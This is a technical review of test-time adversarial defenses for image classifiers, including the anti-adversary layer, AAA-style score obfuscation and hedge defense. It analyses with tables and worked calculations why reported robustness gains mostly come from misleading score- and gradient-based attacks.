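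Adding the layer to five robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks raised their accuracy under AutoAttack by 18.6 to 20.7 points, and two CIFAR-100 networks gained 10 to 12 points. On the CIFAR-10 AWP network, accuracy rose from 60.53% to 79.21% under AutoAttack and from 66.2% to 80.7% under Square.

These results suggest that the attacks failed for technical reasons. A gradient attack such as APGD can use everything that a query attack such as Square can, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. This held for a network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, where accuracy was 62.2% under APGD and 64.9% under Square. With the layer added, accuracy was 81.1% under APGD but only 78.0% under Square. FAB lowered the accuracy of f by 27 points from its clean accuracy, but lowered that of the defended AWP network by only 1.2 points.

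Alfarra and colleagues also varied the two settings on the AWP network. With K = 2, every α between 8/255 and 0.3 raised robust accuracy by at least 10 points and hardly affected clean accuracy, even though the largest setting allows a shift of 0.6 per pixel value. With α = 0.15, robust accuracy kept rising as K increased from 1 to 5. Under AutoAttack, it was 74.47% with one step and 79.21% with two. They conclude that the better the layer solves its minimization problem, the more robust the classifier becomes. But a better solution also pushes confidence closer to 100%, which makes errors harder for an attack to find. Measured accuracy would therefore rise with K even if the layer only hid errors instead of removing them.

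### Tests with label-only and transferred attacks

Croce and colleagues tested both explanations on the AWP network with two attacks that don't read scores from g. They ran the decision-based attack RayS with 10,000 queries, and they computed APGD perturbations on f and transferred them to g.

| Attack on the AWP network | Accuracy of f | Accuracy of g |
|---|---|---|
| NES (scores) | 80.1% | 86.9% |
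| Bandits (scores) | 71.5% | 87.4% |
| Square (scores) | 66.2% | 80.7% |
| APGD on cross-entropy (gradients) | 63.81% | 80.65% |
| FAB (gradients) | 60.98% | 87.06% |
| AutoAttack (all four attacks) | 60.53% | 79.21% |
| RayS (labels only) | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| APGD computed on f, then transferred | 63.7% | 63.7% |

The last two rows are from Croce and colleagues, and the others are from Alfarra and colleagues. The layer appeared to help in every test where the attacker used scores or gradients from g, but made no difference in the two tests where the attacker used neither.

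Alfarra and colleagues had tested decision-based attacks on 100 images. Under one attack, the AWP network's accuracy was 86.0% with and without the layer. Under another, it was 85.0% without the layer and 86.0% with it. They describe this as a notable improvement, but the difference is one image. Clean accuracy was 88.0%, so the attacks barely worked even on the undefended network. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra and colleagues used the attack incorrectly or ran too few iterations.

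### Why the layer misleads score-based attacks

A score-based attack makes a small change to the image and checks whether the scores moved in the right direction. In the one-dimensional example, moving the input from 0.20 to 0.14 lowers the confidence of f by 8 points and that of g by half a point. SimBA succeeds in this example because even the smaller drop is in the right direction. In a real network, however, the change in scores can disappear completely.

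One cause is rounding. Croce and colleagues explain that the layer forces high confidence almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and causes numerical problems for PGD and for score-based attacks such as Square. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. Suppose the curve in the example is twelve times as steep, with a slope of 120, and the clean input is at 0.10. The logit gap for f is then 12, and the loss is tiny but still positive, so an attacker can measure whether it rises. The layer's first step moves every positive input to at least 0.15, where the gap is at least 18 and the probability rounds to 1. The loss the attacker gets from g is therefore exactly zero at every point between the clean input and the boundary, so no small step appears better than any other.

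Attacks that compare raw logits avoid this rounding, but they probably fail in part because the layer's shift is unstable. If the attacker's change flips the sign of the gradient for one pixel value, the layer moves that value 0.15 down instead of 0.15 up. The difference of 0.30 is almost ten times the largest change the attacker may make directly. The scores of g may then reflect these flips more than the change the attacker wanted to test.

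Neither effect hinders RayS. It picks a direction, searches along it for the distance at which the label changes, and then looks for another direction in which that distance is shorter. RayS uses only the predicted labels, which are the same for g and f apart from the rare exceptions. It therefore runs nearly the same search on both classifiers, and their accuracy under attack is the same.

### An upper bound described as a lower bound

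The simplest way around the defense is to attack f. Alfarra and colleagues write that an attacker who knows about the layer can do this, and that every adversarial example found this way also fools g. They conclude from this that f's robust accuracy is a lower bound for g's.

Their argument instead gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy of g. AutoAttack finds an error within the budget for about 3,950 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on the AWP network, including those that f mislabels without an attack. If those errors carry over to g, its true robust accuracy is at most about 60.5%, almost 19 points below the 79.21% in the table.

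For f's robust accuracy to be a lower bound on g's, the converse must also hold, so that every image that fools g fools f. It does hold, because the two classifiers assign the same labels, but this makes their robust accuracies equal. Calling f's accuracy a lower bound suggests that the layer can help and never hurt, and Alfarra and colleagues do claim a worst-case improvement under adaptive attacks elsewhere in the paper.

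### How realistic the query attacker is

Alfarra and colleagues defend the method mainly by arguing that the worst case may matter little in practice. Commercial image-recognition services usually don't publish their networks, so outsiders can only submit images and read the answers. They call an attacker with complete knowledge of the layer the least realistic case. They also suggest that if two classifiers are equally robust in the worst case, a company should prefer the one that better resists query attacks.

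Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that score-based attacks can halve a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy within 100 queries per image, while decision-based attacks need thousands. They also argue that services have to publish scores because users need to know when a prediction is likely to be wrong. An attacker who wants to exploit knowledge of the defense would first have to find out which defense the service uses, which takes more queries and manual work.

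The argument about the number of queries has some force, because forcing attackers to use labels alone does protect a service that cuts off users after a few hundred queries or watches for long series of nearly identical images. But Alfarra and colleagues allowed NES 10,000 queries per image, and RayS needed no more than that to reduce the defended classifier's accuracy to 66.6%. A service that returns scores also returns a label, so an attacker who can make that many queries can switch to RayS. The attacker only has to suspect that the scores are unreliable and doesn't need to know anything about the defense.

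A service that uses the AWP weights can't rely on keeping its network secret, because the weights are public and anyone can use them to compute adversarial examples without querying the service. If the service trained its own network and keeps it secret, the attacker has to use a substitute, which usually makes the attack much weaker.

The layer also makes the scores less useful to honest users. In the one-dimensional example, it raises the confidence in a wrong label from 73% to 98%. A service that can accept less useful scores could also publish none, which would stop every score-based attack without extra computation.

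### Defenses that change only the scores

If the only benefit of moving the image is to mislead the attacker's measurements, the defender doesn't need to move it. Chen and colleagues' method, AAA, changes the logits after classification, without changing the image or the network. In a score-based attack, the attacker tries to reduce the margin between the two highest logits to zero. AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of width 6 and mirrors each margin around the midpoint of its interval, so a true margin of 5 is reported as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. When the attacker lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises, so the attacker rejects the step. The reported margin never becomes negative, so the label stays the same.

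Their main test used an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.8%. The Square attack, with 2,500 queries and a budget of 8/255, reduced its accuracy to 0.09%. Under the same attack, the network with AAA kept an accuracy of 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network without AAA. The network with AAA still had almost no robustness against an attacker who ignores the scores. Chen and colleagues say that AAA does not protect against white-box, transfer or decision-based attacks, and that it would raise accuracy under AutoAttack "in an undesirable manner".

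Adding AAA to the adversarially trained network raised accuracy under Square from 67.44% to 80.13%. The anti-adversary layer produced a similar gain on the AWP network, from 66.2% to 80.7%. The networks and attack settings were different, but the similar gains suggest that the layer's improvement against Square comes from its effect on the scores. AAA also needs much less computation than the layer, increasing the time per image only from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds. It made the scores more useful as well, lowering the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

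These defenses can still fail against attackers who keep using the scores. An attacker who suspects mirrored margins can look for steps that make the reported margin rise. This attack reduced accuracy with AAA from 81.4% to 57.3% after only 100 queries. Chen and colleagues responded with a second version that follows a sine curve, which makes the reported margin misleading in some ranges and accurate in others. Its accuracy was 78.3% under the ordinary Square attack and 76.4% under the reversed attack.

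In 2026 two groups defeated the sine version with the same idea. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) have the attack switch between lowering and raising the reported margin each time it gets stuck, which lets it escape. On a CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value, this increased Square's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks needed about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115, so AAA still slowed them considerably.

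In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used a nearly identical attack and two others that sometimes accept a step that appears worse. They tested each defense on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly, with 2,500 queries per image and a budget of 0.05. The table shows their results for one of three networks.

| Defense | Accuracy under ordinary Square | Lowest accuracy under any of the four versions |
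|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Random input noise (0.02) | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA, mirrored | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, sine | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 66.3% |

Mirrored AAA looks like the best defense in the table under the ordinary attack, but once the attacker adapts, only having no defense is worse. Fu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, divides the margins into many narrow strips. As the true margin rises, the reported margin rises in every second strip and falls in the others, so an attacker can't rely on searching in either direction for long. This method held up best against the adaptive attacks, but its designers chose those attacks, and a different one might lower its accuracy further.

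Dashtbani and colleagues instead multiply all logits by a new random factor for each query, for example between 0.5 and 1,000. Large factors push the probabilities toward 0 and 1, much as the anti-adversary layer does, but without computing gradients. On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the Square attack's success rate from 100% to 43%. An attacker can partly undo this by repeating each query and averaging the scores. Ten repetitions raised the success rate from 40% to 55% with factors between 0.5 and 10, but only from 36% to 43% with factors up to 1,000.

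*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these defenses. It uses the derivatives of the logits with respect to the image to choose the reported probabilities, so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points away from the true one. On a CIFAR-10 network, with at most 1,000 queries, Square succeeded on 31% of images against this defense, 43% against the sine version of AAA and 47% against random scaling. However, the reported probabilities on ImageNet differed from the true ones by a total of 0.58 on average, about twice as much as with AAA.

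Javeri and colleagues also tried averaging and the pendulum attack on an ImageNet network. They report that these adaptive attacks succeeded at most 30.1% of the time against their own defense, 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA. Ordinary Square did better against their defense on the same network, succeeding on 33.8% of images, so 33.8% is the safer figure.

None of these methods changes the predicted label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limited effect on decision-based attacks, and Fu and colleagues write that theirs "neither helps nor harms" against these attacks.

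## Hedge defense: attacking every class at once

The anti-adversary layer relies on the label that f predicts, so it can't correct that label when it is wrong. Hedge defense instead raises the loss summed over all classes, which amounts to attacking every class at once, including the correct one. Wu and colleagues expect the correct class to withstand this attack better than the wrong ones, which would restore the correct label for some adversarial images.

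### The algorithm

The defender chooses a limit ε_d for the defensive perturbation, a step size η and a number of steps K. The defaults are ε_d = 8/255, η = 4/255 and K = 20, the same settings that Wu and colleagues use for PGD.

1. Add uniform random noise to the incoming image, changing each pixel value by at most ε_d.
2. Run f on the current image and compute the cross-entropy loss for each of the C classes, as if each were the true label. Add up the C losses.
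3. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the image, and move every pixel value by η in the direction that raises the total.
4. Project back into the allowed set, so that no pixel value differs from the incoming image by more than ε_d.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run K times. Then run f on the result and return its label.

In one line, steps 2 to 4 are

x(k+1) = Π( x(k) + η · sign(∇ Σ CE(x(k), c)) ), with the sum over all classes c

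The defense is PGD with a different loss, and it centers the projection on the incoming image because the defender doesn't have the clean one. If the attacker has used a budget of 8/255, the final image can differ from the clean one by up to 16/255 per pixel value. That is much less than the 77/255 that the anti-adversary layer allows by default.

One forward pass gives the losses for all classes, so the computation per step hardly depends on the number of classes. Croce and colleagues count 21 forward and 20 backward passes per image, and in their tests inference took 46 times as long as with f alone. A defender could probably avoid much of this computation by taking fewer steps, because Wu and colleagues found that the benefit levels off after a few. The limit ε_d isn't critical, since values from 4/255 to 32/255 all clearly raised accuracy under a C&W attack on the static model.

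The name comes from hedge funds, which Wu and colleagues describe as investing in contradictory assets to limit the risk of any single investment. A defender who attacked only one class would be betting that this class is wrong. The losses of different classes are contradictory in a similar sense, because softmax probabilities sum to 1. When one class's probability falls, its loss rises, and the loss of at least one other class must fall.

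### Distance from the uniform distribution

Raising the total loss is the same as moving the prediction away from the uniform distribution u, which gives every class a probability of 1/C. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Between u and the prediction p it is

KL(u, p) = Σ (1/C) · log( (1/C) / p_c ) = −log C − (1/C) · Σ log p_c

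Since −log p_c is the loss for class c, multiplying both sides by C and rearranging gives

Σ CE(x, c) = C · KL(u, p) + C · log C

Since C is fixed, the same images maximize both sides. Wu and colleagues mistakenly print the constant as log C, but this doesn't affect the gradient. They also ran the defense with the KL divergence as its objective, and it performed exactly the same.

For a network with three classes, the smallest possible total of the cross-entropy losses over all classes is 3.30, reached when each class has probability one third. A clean image with logits 5, 3 and 0 has a total of 7.40. If an attack changes the logits to 3.9, 4.1 and 0, the predicted label switches to the second class and the total falls to 6.12. The attack has moved the prediction closer to uniform, and hedge defense would move it away again.

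Wu and colleagues give two explanations for this. The first is that attacks usually leave the network with low confidence, so moving away from the uniform distribution may restore the sharper predictions typical of clean images. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) provides some evidence for this. It points out that adversarial examples are easy to recognize if the attack stops when the predicted class has a probability of about 50%, because the top probability on clean images tends to be higher. But PGD doesn't stop there, and can leave the network highly confident in the wrong class.

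The objective also doesn't measure confidence in the usual sense. With three classes, a prediction of (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) is undecided between the first two, while (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) clearly favors the first. Yet KL(u, p) is 0.91 for the undecided prediction and only 0.51 for the clear one, because the logarithm gives a lot of weight to the very unlikely class. The 2016 paper uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p, u), which is 0.36 for the undecided prediction and 0.46 for the clear one. Hedge defense can therefore raise its objective by making an unlikely class even less likely, without giving any of the leading classes a clear lead.

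The second reading comes from research on recognizing images that belong to none of the network's classes. A popular technique, outlier exposure, trains the network to give nearly uniform predictions on such images. Maximizing the divergence from uniform does the opposite, so Wu and colleagues suggest that it favors predictions more typical of the training distribution. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) found that the gradient of the same divergence with respect to the network's weights is larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and they used this difference to build a detector. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, their detector wrongly accepted 54.7% of unfamiliar ones on an ImageNet benchmark, compared with 71.0% for the best earlier method.

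This supports the second reading only loosely. Huang and colleagues found that the size of the gradient identifies unfamiliar images better than the divergence does, and hedge defense maximizes the divergence. Their unfamiliar images were photographs and textures from categories outside the classifier's training set, whereas an attacked image still shows something from a category the classifier knows.

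Neither reading explains why the network should become confident in the correct class. If two classes swap their probabilities, the total loss stays the same, so a confident wrong prediction gives the same total loss as an equally confident right one. Any tendency toward the correct class must come from how the losses change as the image moves.

### The premise that the true class is flatter

Wu and colleagues base this preference on the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a function's value per unit of change in the image, within a small neighborhood. If the function is smooth, the constant equals the largest gradient norm in that neighborhood, so it is larger where the function is steeper.

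Hedge defense rests on the premise that, after adversarial training, the loss for the true class has a smaller Lipschitz constant than the losses for the false classes, around both clean images and adversarial examples. When the defender sums the gradients for all classes, the steeper ones dominate, so moving the input mainly raises the losses of the false classes. Because the losses trade off against each other, the loss of the true class falls. On a clean image, the true class already scores highest, and it should continue to do so for the same reason.

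Some of the same researchers had already linked adversarial training to flatness in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020). They point out that adversarial training penalizes how much an attacker can raise the loss for the true label. This increase is at most ε_a times the local Lipschitz constant of that loss, so a network can reduce the penalty by making that loss flatter. The argument doesn't cover the losses for the other labels, and the premise depends on how the true label's loss compares with them.

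*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the constant for whole networks by searching around each CIFAR-10 test image for the small change that alters the outputs most. The average was 425.7 after ordinary training, 26.2 after adversarial training, and 13.1 after TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. Adversarial training therefore makes networks much flatter, but these figures add up the changes in all outputs, so they also don't show whether the true class is flatter than the rest.

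Wu and colleagues compared the estimated constants of individual classes on a TRADES network for CIFAR-10. For attacked images that hedge defense had corrected, the false class generally had a larger constant than the true class, as the premise predicts. The reverse was generally true for the smaller number of images whose label hedge defense had changed from correct to wrong.

This fits the premise, but Wu and colleagues included only images that hedge defense had corrected. A label can change from false to true only if the false class's score falls relative to the true class's as the image moves, so some difference in slope is unsurprising among these images. Measuring how often the true class is flatter would also require the attacked images that hedge defense failed to correct. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether they estimated the constants for the logits, the probabilities or the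 losses, which matters for the softmax calculation below.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues started with the 8,492 clean test images that the TRADES network classified correctly. They attacked these images with PGD, which fooled the network on 2,908 and failed on the other 5,584. They then ran PGD again on all the resulting images, this time against whichever class the network predicted for each one.

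| Prediction after the first attack | Images | Label changed by the second attack | Correct label restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,908 | 2,889 (99%) | 1,928 (66%) |
| Correct | 5,584 | 2,551 (46%) | – |

Wrong predictions were much easier to overturn than correct ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the steeper slopes of the false classes, but part of the difference follows from how they produced the images. Each of the 2,908 adversarial examples lies within 8/255 of a clean image that the network classifies correctly. If the second attack had the same budget, it could always remove the wrong label by returning to the clean image. For the 5,584 correct predictions, there may be no image within the budget that changes the label. The 66% is more informative, since an attack that leaves the wrong class could have ended in any of eight other wrong classes. Even so, the true class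 is often the closest one, because the adversarial example was made from an image in that class.

These figures also show why a defender can't simply attack the predicted class. The second attack restored 1,928 correct labels but destroyed 2,551, reducing the number of correctly classified images from 5,584 to 4,961. The damage would be greater on clean images, because attacking a correct prediction is the same as running PGD against the true label, which fooled the network on 34% of the images it had classified correctly.

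The premise also restricts where hedge defense can work. *Diversifying Counterattacks*, a 2025 paper on defending CLIP, lists hedge defense's reliance on adversarially trained networks as a limitation. On a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 0% with or without hedge defense.

### The linear model in numbers

Numbers show how the premise works in Wu and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where the learned boundary is slightly off the correct one at 0. Wherever a class is the true one, its score has slope k_t, and the score of the false class has the much larger slope k_f. With k_t = 1 and k_f = 10, the learned scores for positive inputs are

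score of +1: x − 1.1
score of −1: −10x

The 1.1 is the learning error, which equals ζ(k_t + k_f) for a boundary that is off by ζ = 0.1. The two scores are equal at x = 0.1, which matches this offset. The attacker and the defender can each move the input by up to ε = 0.3.

| Input | Score of +1 | Score of −1 | Sum of scores | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (clean) | −0.75 | −3.50 | −4.25 | +1 |
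| 0.05 (after the attack) | −1.05 | −0.50 | −1.55 | −1 |
| 0.35 (after the defense) | −0.75 | −3.50 | −4.25 | +1 |

The defender attacks both classes by moving the input in the direction that lowers the sum of their scores. Moving the input right by 0.3 raises the score of +1 by 0.3 and lowers the score of −1 by 3, so the defender moves it right, which restores its original position and label.

The correction also works for a larger learning error, but only on inputs that the classifier labels correctly without an attack. If the learned boundary is at 0.4, an input attacked from 0.5 to 0.2 returns to 0.5 and gets the right label. An input attacked from 0.35 to 0.05 returns to 0.35, which the classifier mislabels even without an attack. A larger defensive perturbation could correct this error too, but Wu and colleagues warn against making ε_d too large, because adversarial training protects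 the classifier only near clean images, and farther away the true class may no longer be flatter.

The model also omits the random start. From 0.05, noise of up to 0.3 can move the input anywhere between −0.25 and 0.35. In about 42% of runs, it would land below zero, where the slopes change roles and the defender moves it left, to the wrong label. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the effects of the noise largely cancel out, so the random start should matter much less.

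### What softmax changes

A more important difference is that the linear model uses raw scores, while the algorithm uses cross-entropy losses, which pass through softmax. Wu and colleagues don't work out the gradient of their objective, and the calculations that follow are not theirs. In terms of the logits, the total loss is

Σ CE(x, c) = C · log( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C) ) − (z_1 + … + z_C)

Differentiating the first term gives C·p_k times the gradient of each logit, and differentiating the second gives −1 times that gradient. The gradient of the total is therefore

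Σ (C·p_k − 1) ∇z_k, with the sum over all classes k

The weight C·p_k − 1 is positive for classes with probability above 1/C and negative for those below it. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives an attacked image a probability of 0.50 for the false class, 0.40 for the true class and 0.0125 for each of the other eight. The weights are then +4, +3 and −0.875. Although hedge defense nominally attacks every class, it raises the logits of the two leading classes and lowers those of the unlikely ones.

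If the defender could change the logits directly, attacking every class at once would never correct a label. The class with the highest logit has the largest weight, so its lead would only grow. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves the opposite effect for outlier exposure, where training toward the uniform distribution shrinks the gaps between logits. But the defender can only change the image, and every change affects all the logits together, so a correction depends on how the logits are linked.

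With two classes, the link can't help. The two weights are 2p_1 − 1 and its negative, so the gradient becomes

(2p_1 − 1) · ∇(z_1 − z_2)

The movement raises the margin of whichever class is ahead. If class 1 is ahead, the factor is positive and the margin z_1 − z_2 grows. The label stays the same unless the random start or an overly long step crosses the boundary. The signed steps have the same direction as those of the anti-adversary layer.

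The linear model has only two classes, so the actual algorithm would fail on it. At the attacked input 0.05, softmax turns the scores −1.05 and −0.50 into probabilities of 0.37 for +1 and 0.63 for −1. The slopes of the scores are 1 and −10, so the slope of the total loss is (−0.27 × 1) + (0.27 × −10), or about −2.95. The defender therefore has to move the input left to raise the total loss. This takes the input to −0.25 and raises the confidence in the wrong label from 63% to 98%.

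With three classes, a correction is possible. Take an attacked image with these values, where the slope is the change in each logit per unit of movement in some direction:

| Class | Probability | Weight 3p − 1 | Slope of the logit | Weight × slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, currently predicted | 0.45 | +0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| True | 0.40 | +0.20 | 1 | +0.20 |
| Other | 0.15 | −0.55 | −2 | +1.10 |

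The total loss has a slope of 1.30, so the defender moves forward. The true class's logit rises while the false class's logit stays the same. After the defender moves 0.12, the true class overtakes the false one. At 0.2, the probabilities are 0.43 for the false class, 0.47 for the true class and 0.10 for the other class.

Most of the slope comes from the third class, which is neither the predicted label nor the correct one. If its logit had a slope of +2 instead of −2, the total would have a slope of −0.90. The defender would then move backward, lowering the true class's logit and strengthening the wrong label. The calculation also does not depend on which class is correct, so if the class at 0.45 were the true one, the same forward movement would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

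These examples also clarify what the premise about slopes can explain. Let g_f and g_t be the gradients of the losses for the false and the true class, and suppose that the defender follows g_f + g_t, without the sign operation and without the other classes. The false class's loss then grows relative to the true class's loss at the rate

(g_f + g_t) · (g_f − g_t) = ‖g_f‖² − ‖g_t‖²

This is positive exactly when the false class has the steeper loss, as Wu and colleagues assume. But with only two classes, this can't happen with softmax when the prediction is wrong. The slope of each class's loss is proportional to the probability of the other class, so the false class, which has the higher probability, has the flatter loss.

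With more classes, the false class can have the steeper loss, but a correction doesn't require it. In the three-class example, the prediction is corrected even though the true class has the steeper loss, with a slope of −0.90 against 0.10 for the false class. A correction depends on whether the true class gains on the false one in the direction that raises the total loss, and the unlikely classes can largely determine that direction. On a well-trained robust network, moving back toward clean images of the true class might lower the logits of all the wrong classes together, which would make corrections common. That would fit the second reading of the KL divergence, though neither of the experiments on slopes tests it.

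### One random class per step, and the procedure in reverse

Wu and colleagues also tried a version that draws one class at random in each step and raises only the loss for that class. Its average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the sum over all classes. On adversarially trained networks, it improved accuracy about as much as the standard version did. On the ordinary network, it raised accuracy under PGD from zero to around 1/C, or 10% for CIFAR-10. Random guessing would achieve the same accuracy, so the defense probably scrambled the predictions rather than recovering the correct labels.

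Hedge defense can be reversed into an attack that lowers the total loss instead of raising it, which pulls the prediction toward the uniform distribution. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label, since the total covers every label equally. This attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 94.78% to 21.06%, but the TRADES network's only from 84.92% to 79.97%. It is much weaker than PGD with the true label, which reduced the two networks to 0% and about 56%. It is probably weaker partly because the pull toward uniform predictions weakens as the leading classes become equally likely, and once another class becomes the most likely, the objective doesn't push the image further past the boundary.

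Wu and colleagues present the reversed attack to help explain why hedge defense adds robustness. It is weak evidence, because the anti-adversary layer also becomes an attack when reversed, yet it corrects no errors when run forward. The reversed layer lowers confidence in the predicted class, which on a correctly classified image is an ordinary attack against the true label.

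## Hedge defense under attack

Wu and colleagues found that hedge defense improved robustness on every adversarially trained network they tested, but almost none of their attacks accounted for the defense. Two other groups later tested it with stronger attacks and found no reliable improvement.

### Nine attacks that ignore the defense

Wu and colleagues tested hedge defense on 25 robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all from RobustBench. Their appendix lists identical figures for two of the networks, probably by mistake. They used nine attacks with a budget of 8/255: PGD, C&W, DeepFool, two versions of APGD, FAB, Square, RayS and AutoAttack. They computed every attack on the static model and then applied hedge defense to the resulting images, so all nine are transfer attacks.

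To test whether the direction of movement matters, they measured accuracy on the attacked images under three conditions: unchanged, after random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and after hedge defense, which starts with the same noise. These are the results for the strongest network, by Gowal and colleagues (2020).

| Attack | No change | Random noise | Hedge defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 66.16% | 67.76% | 72.66% |
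| Square | 71.76% | 77.58% | 83.30% |
| Worst case over all nine | 66.15% | 66.24% | 68.61% |

Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all nine attacks. Hedge defense raised accuracy by 11.5 points under Square and 6.5 under AutoAttack, but raised worst-case accuracy by only 2.5. The full results for a smaller network by the same group show why.

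| Attack | No change | Random noise | Hedge defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 66.59% | 66.58% | 69.04% |
| AutoAttack | 63.24% | 64.80% | 70.07% |
| APGD, targeted | 63.25% | 64.35% | 70.33% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 65.92% | 66.90% | 71.47% |
| C&W | 64.46% | 68.08% | 76.18% |
| DeepFool | 67.62% | 71.89% | 77.26% |
| RayS | 69.30% | 77.12% | 79.99% |
| FAB | 63.77% | 75.54% | 80.15% |
| Square | 69.07% | 75.30% | 81.11% |
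| Worst case over all nine | 63.22% | 63.08% | 65.70% |

FAB, Square and RayS leave images barely past the decision boundary, and noise alone raised accuracy under these three attacks by 6 to 12 points. Noise made no difference to accuracy under PGD, which pushes images further past the boundary. If hedge defense corrects the FAB and Square versions of an image but not the PGD version, the image still counts as an error in worst-case accuracy.

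The attacks also began to succeed on different images. Without a defense, AutoAttack alone reduced accuracy to 63.24%, and the other eight attacks fooled the network on only two more of the 10,000 test images. With hedge defense, the most effective single attack was plain PGD, one of the weaker ones against the undefended network. It reduced accuracy to 69.04%, more than 3 points above the worst case across all nine attacks.

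Across the 17 networks in the appendix, hedge defense raised worst-case accuracy by 0.9 to 5.4 points, with an average of about 3. Random noise changed it by less than half a point on all but one network. Moving the image in a chosen direction therefore helped against these nine attacks in a way that random movement did not.

On a network without adversarial training, the direction made no difference.

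| Attack on the ordinary network | No change | Random noise | Hedge defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.04% | 84.37% | 84.29% |
| RayS | 0.04% | 79.15% | 79.43% |
| DeepFool | 0.83% | 74.57% | 74.71% |
| Square | 0.39% | 56.41% | 56.37% |
| C&W | 0.00% | 15.97% | 15.66% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With random noise added to its inputs, this network still misclassifies every image under PGD, but testing it only with FAB would make it look more robust than any model on RobustBench. The 20 gradient steps that hedge defense takes after adding the noise have no further effect here. This fits the softmax calculation, in which the steps tend to strengthen whichever class already has the highest probability.

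### Other datasets, clean accuracy and the size of the movement

On CIFAR-100, hedge defense raised the strongest network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.29% to 45.00%, but raised its worst-case accuracy only from 37.26% to 39.78%. Wu and colleagues also tested three CIFAR-10 networks against attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5, and hedge defense raised the networks' worst-case accuracy by 2.3 to 5.0 points.

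The ImageNet tests used two networks, trained with a fast version of adversarial training, and a single attack, PGD with 10 restarts. With 100 steps and a budget of 4/255, hedge defense raised accuracy from 30.13% to 34.71% on a ResNet-50 and from 33.18% to 38.54% on the deeper ResNet-101. At 2/255, the gains were 2.1 and 2.5 points. These gains are hard to interpret without a noise comparison or a second attack. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered the undefended ResNet-50's accuracy from 30.81% to 30.13%, but slightly raised the defended one's, from 34.42% to 34.71%. Running the attack on f for more steps evidently did not make it more effective against g.

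Hedge defense usually lowers clean accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 networks in the appendix, the change ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.8, and all four CIFAR-100 networks lost between 0.5 and 1.3 points.

The defense isn't very sensitive to ε_d, so Wu and colleagues also varied the attack budget on the same TRADES network, with ε_d fixed at 8/255. As the budget grew, hedge defense restored more correct predictions but destroyed about the same number. They conclude that the defense performs better against stronger attacks, though a stronger attack also leaves more errors to correct. The main version of this experiment used C&W, which favors the defense. On the same network, hedge defense raised accuracy from 54.47% to 69.98% under C&W, but only from 55.83% to 58.99% under PGD.

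### The designers' adaptive attacks

In all of these tests, the attacker ignores hedge defense. Wu and colleagues argue that this is the proper way to test it, because including the defense makes attacks much weaker. When they added one step of hedge defense after every step of an attack, accuracy rose above 80%. But an attacker can ignore the defense, so an attack that gets weaker by including it is badly designed, and its failure isn't evidence of robustness.

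Their second attempt computes the gradient of the defended classifier with the chain rule. Let h be the total loss over all classes, and let x_k be the image after k steps of the defense. Leaving out the step size, the sign and the projection, Wu and colleagues write the movement as

M(x′) = x′ + Σ ∇h(x_k), with the sum over the K steps

The gradient that the attacker needs is then

∇CE(M(x′), y) with respect to x′ = ( I + Σ ∇²h(x_k) ) · g_M

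Here I is the identity matrix, and g_M is the gradient of f's loss at the moved image. The matrix ∇²h contains second derivatives, which describe how the defense's own gradients change when the attacker changes x′. Wu and colleagues found that this term was extremely small and took a lot of computation, so they dropped it and kept only g_M, which is equivalent to BPDA with the identity as its approximation.

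The sign operation, which the derivation omits, makes the second-order term even less useful. A tiny change in x′ usually leaves every sign in the defense unchanged, so the moved image shifts by exactly the same amount as x′, except where a pixel value reaches 0 or 1. Occasionally a sign flips and the movement jumps, as with the anti-adversary layer. The attacker can influence the direction of the defense only through these flips, and cannot use derivatives to locate them.

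For other defenses, dropping the second-order term can invalidate the evaluation. *TARO* (2026) re-tested CLIPure, a CLIP-based defense that also optimizes the image at test time. The reported accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack were 91.1% and 88.0%, and both fell to 0.0% when the attack kept the second-order terms. *TARO* does not test hedge defense, where the attacker would have to replace the sign with a smooth function before keeping the term could help.

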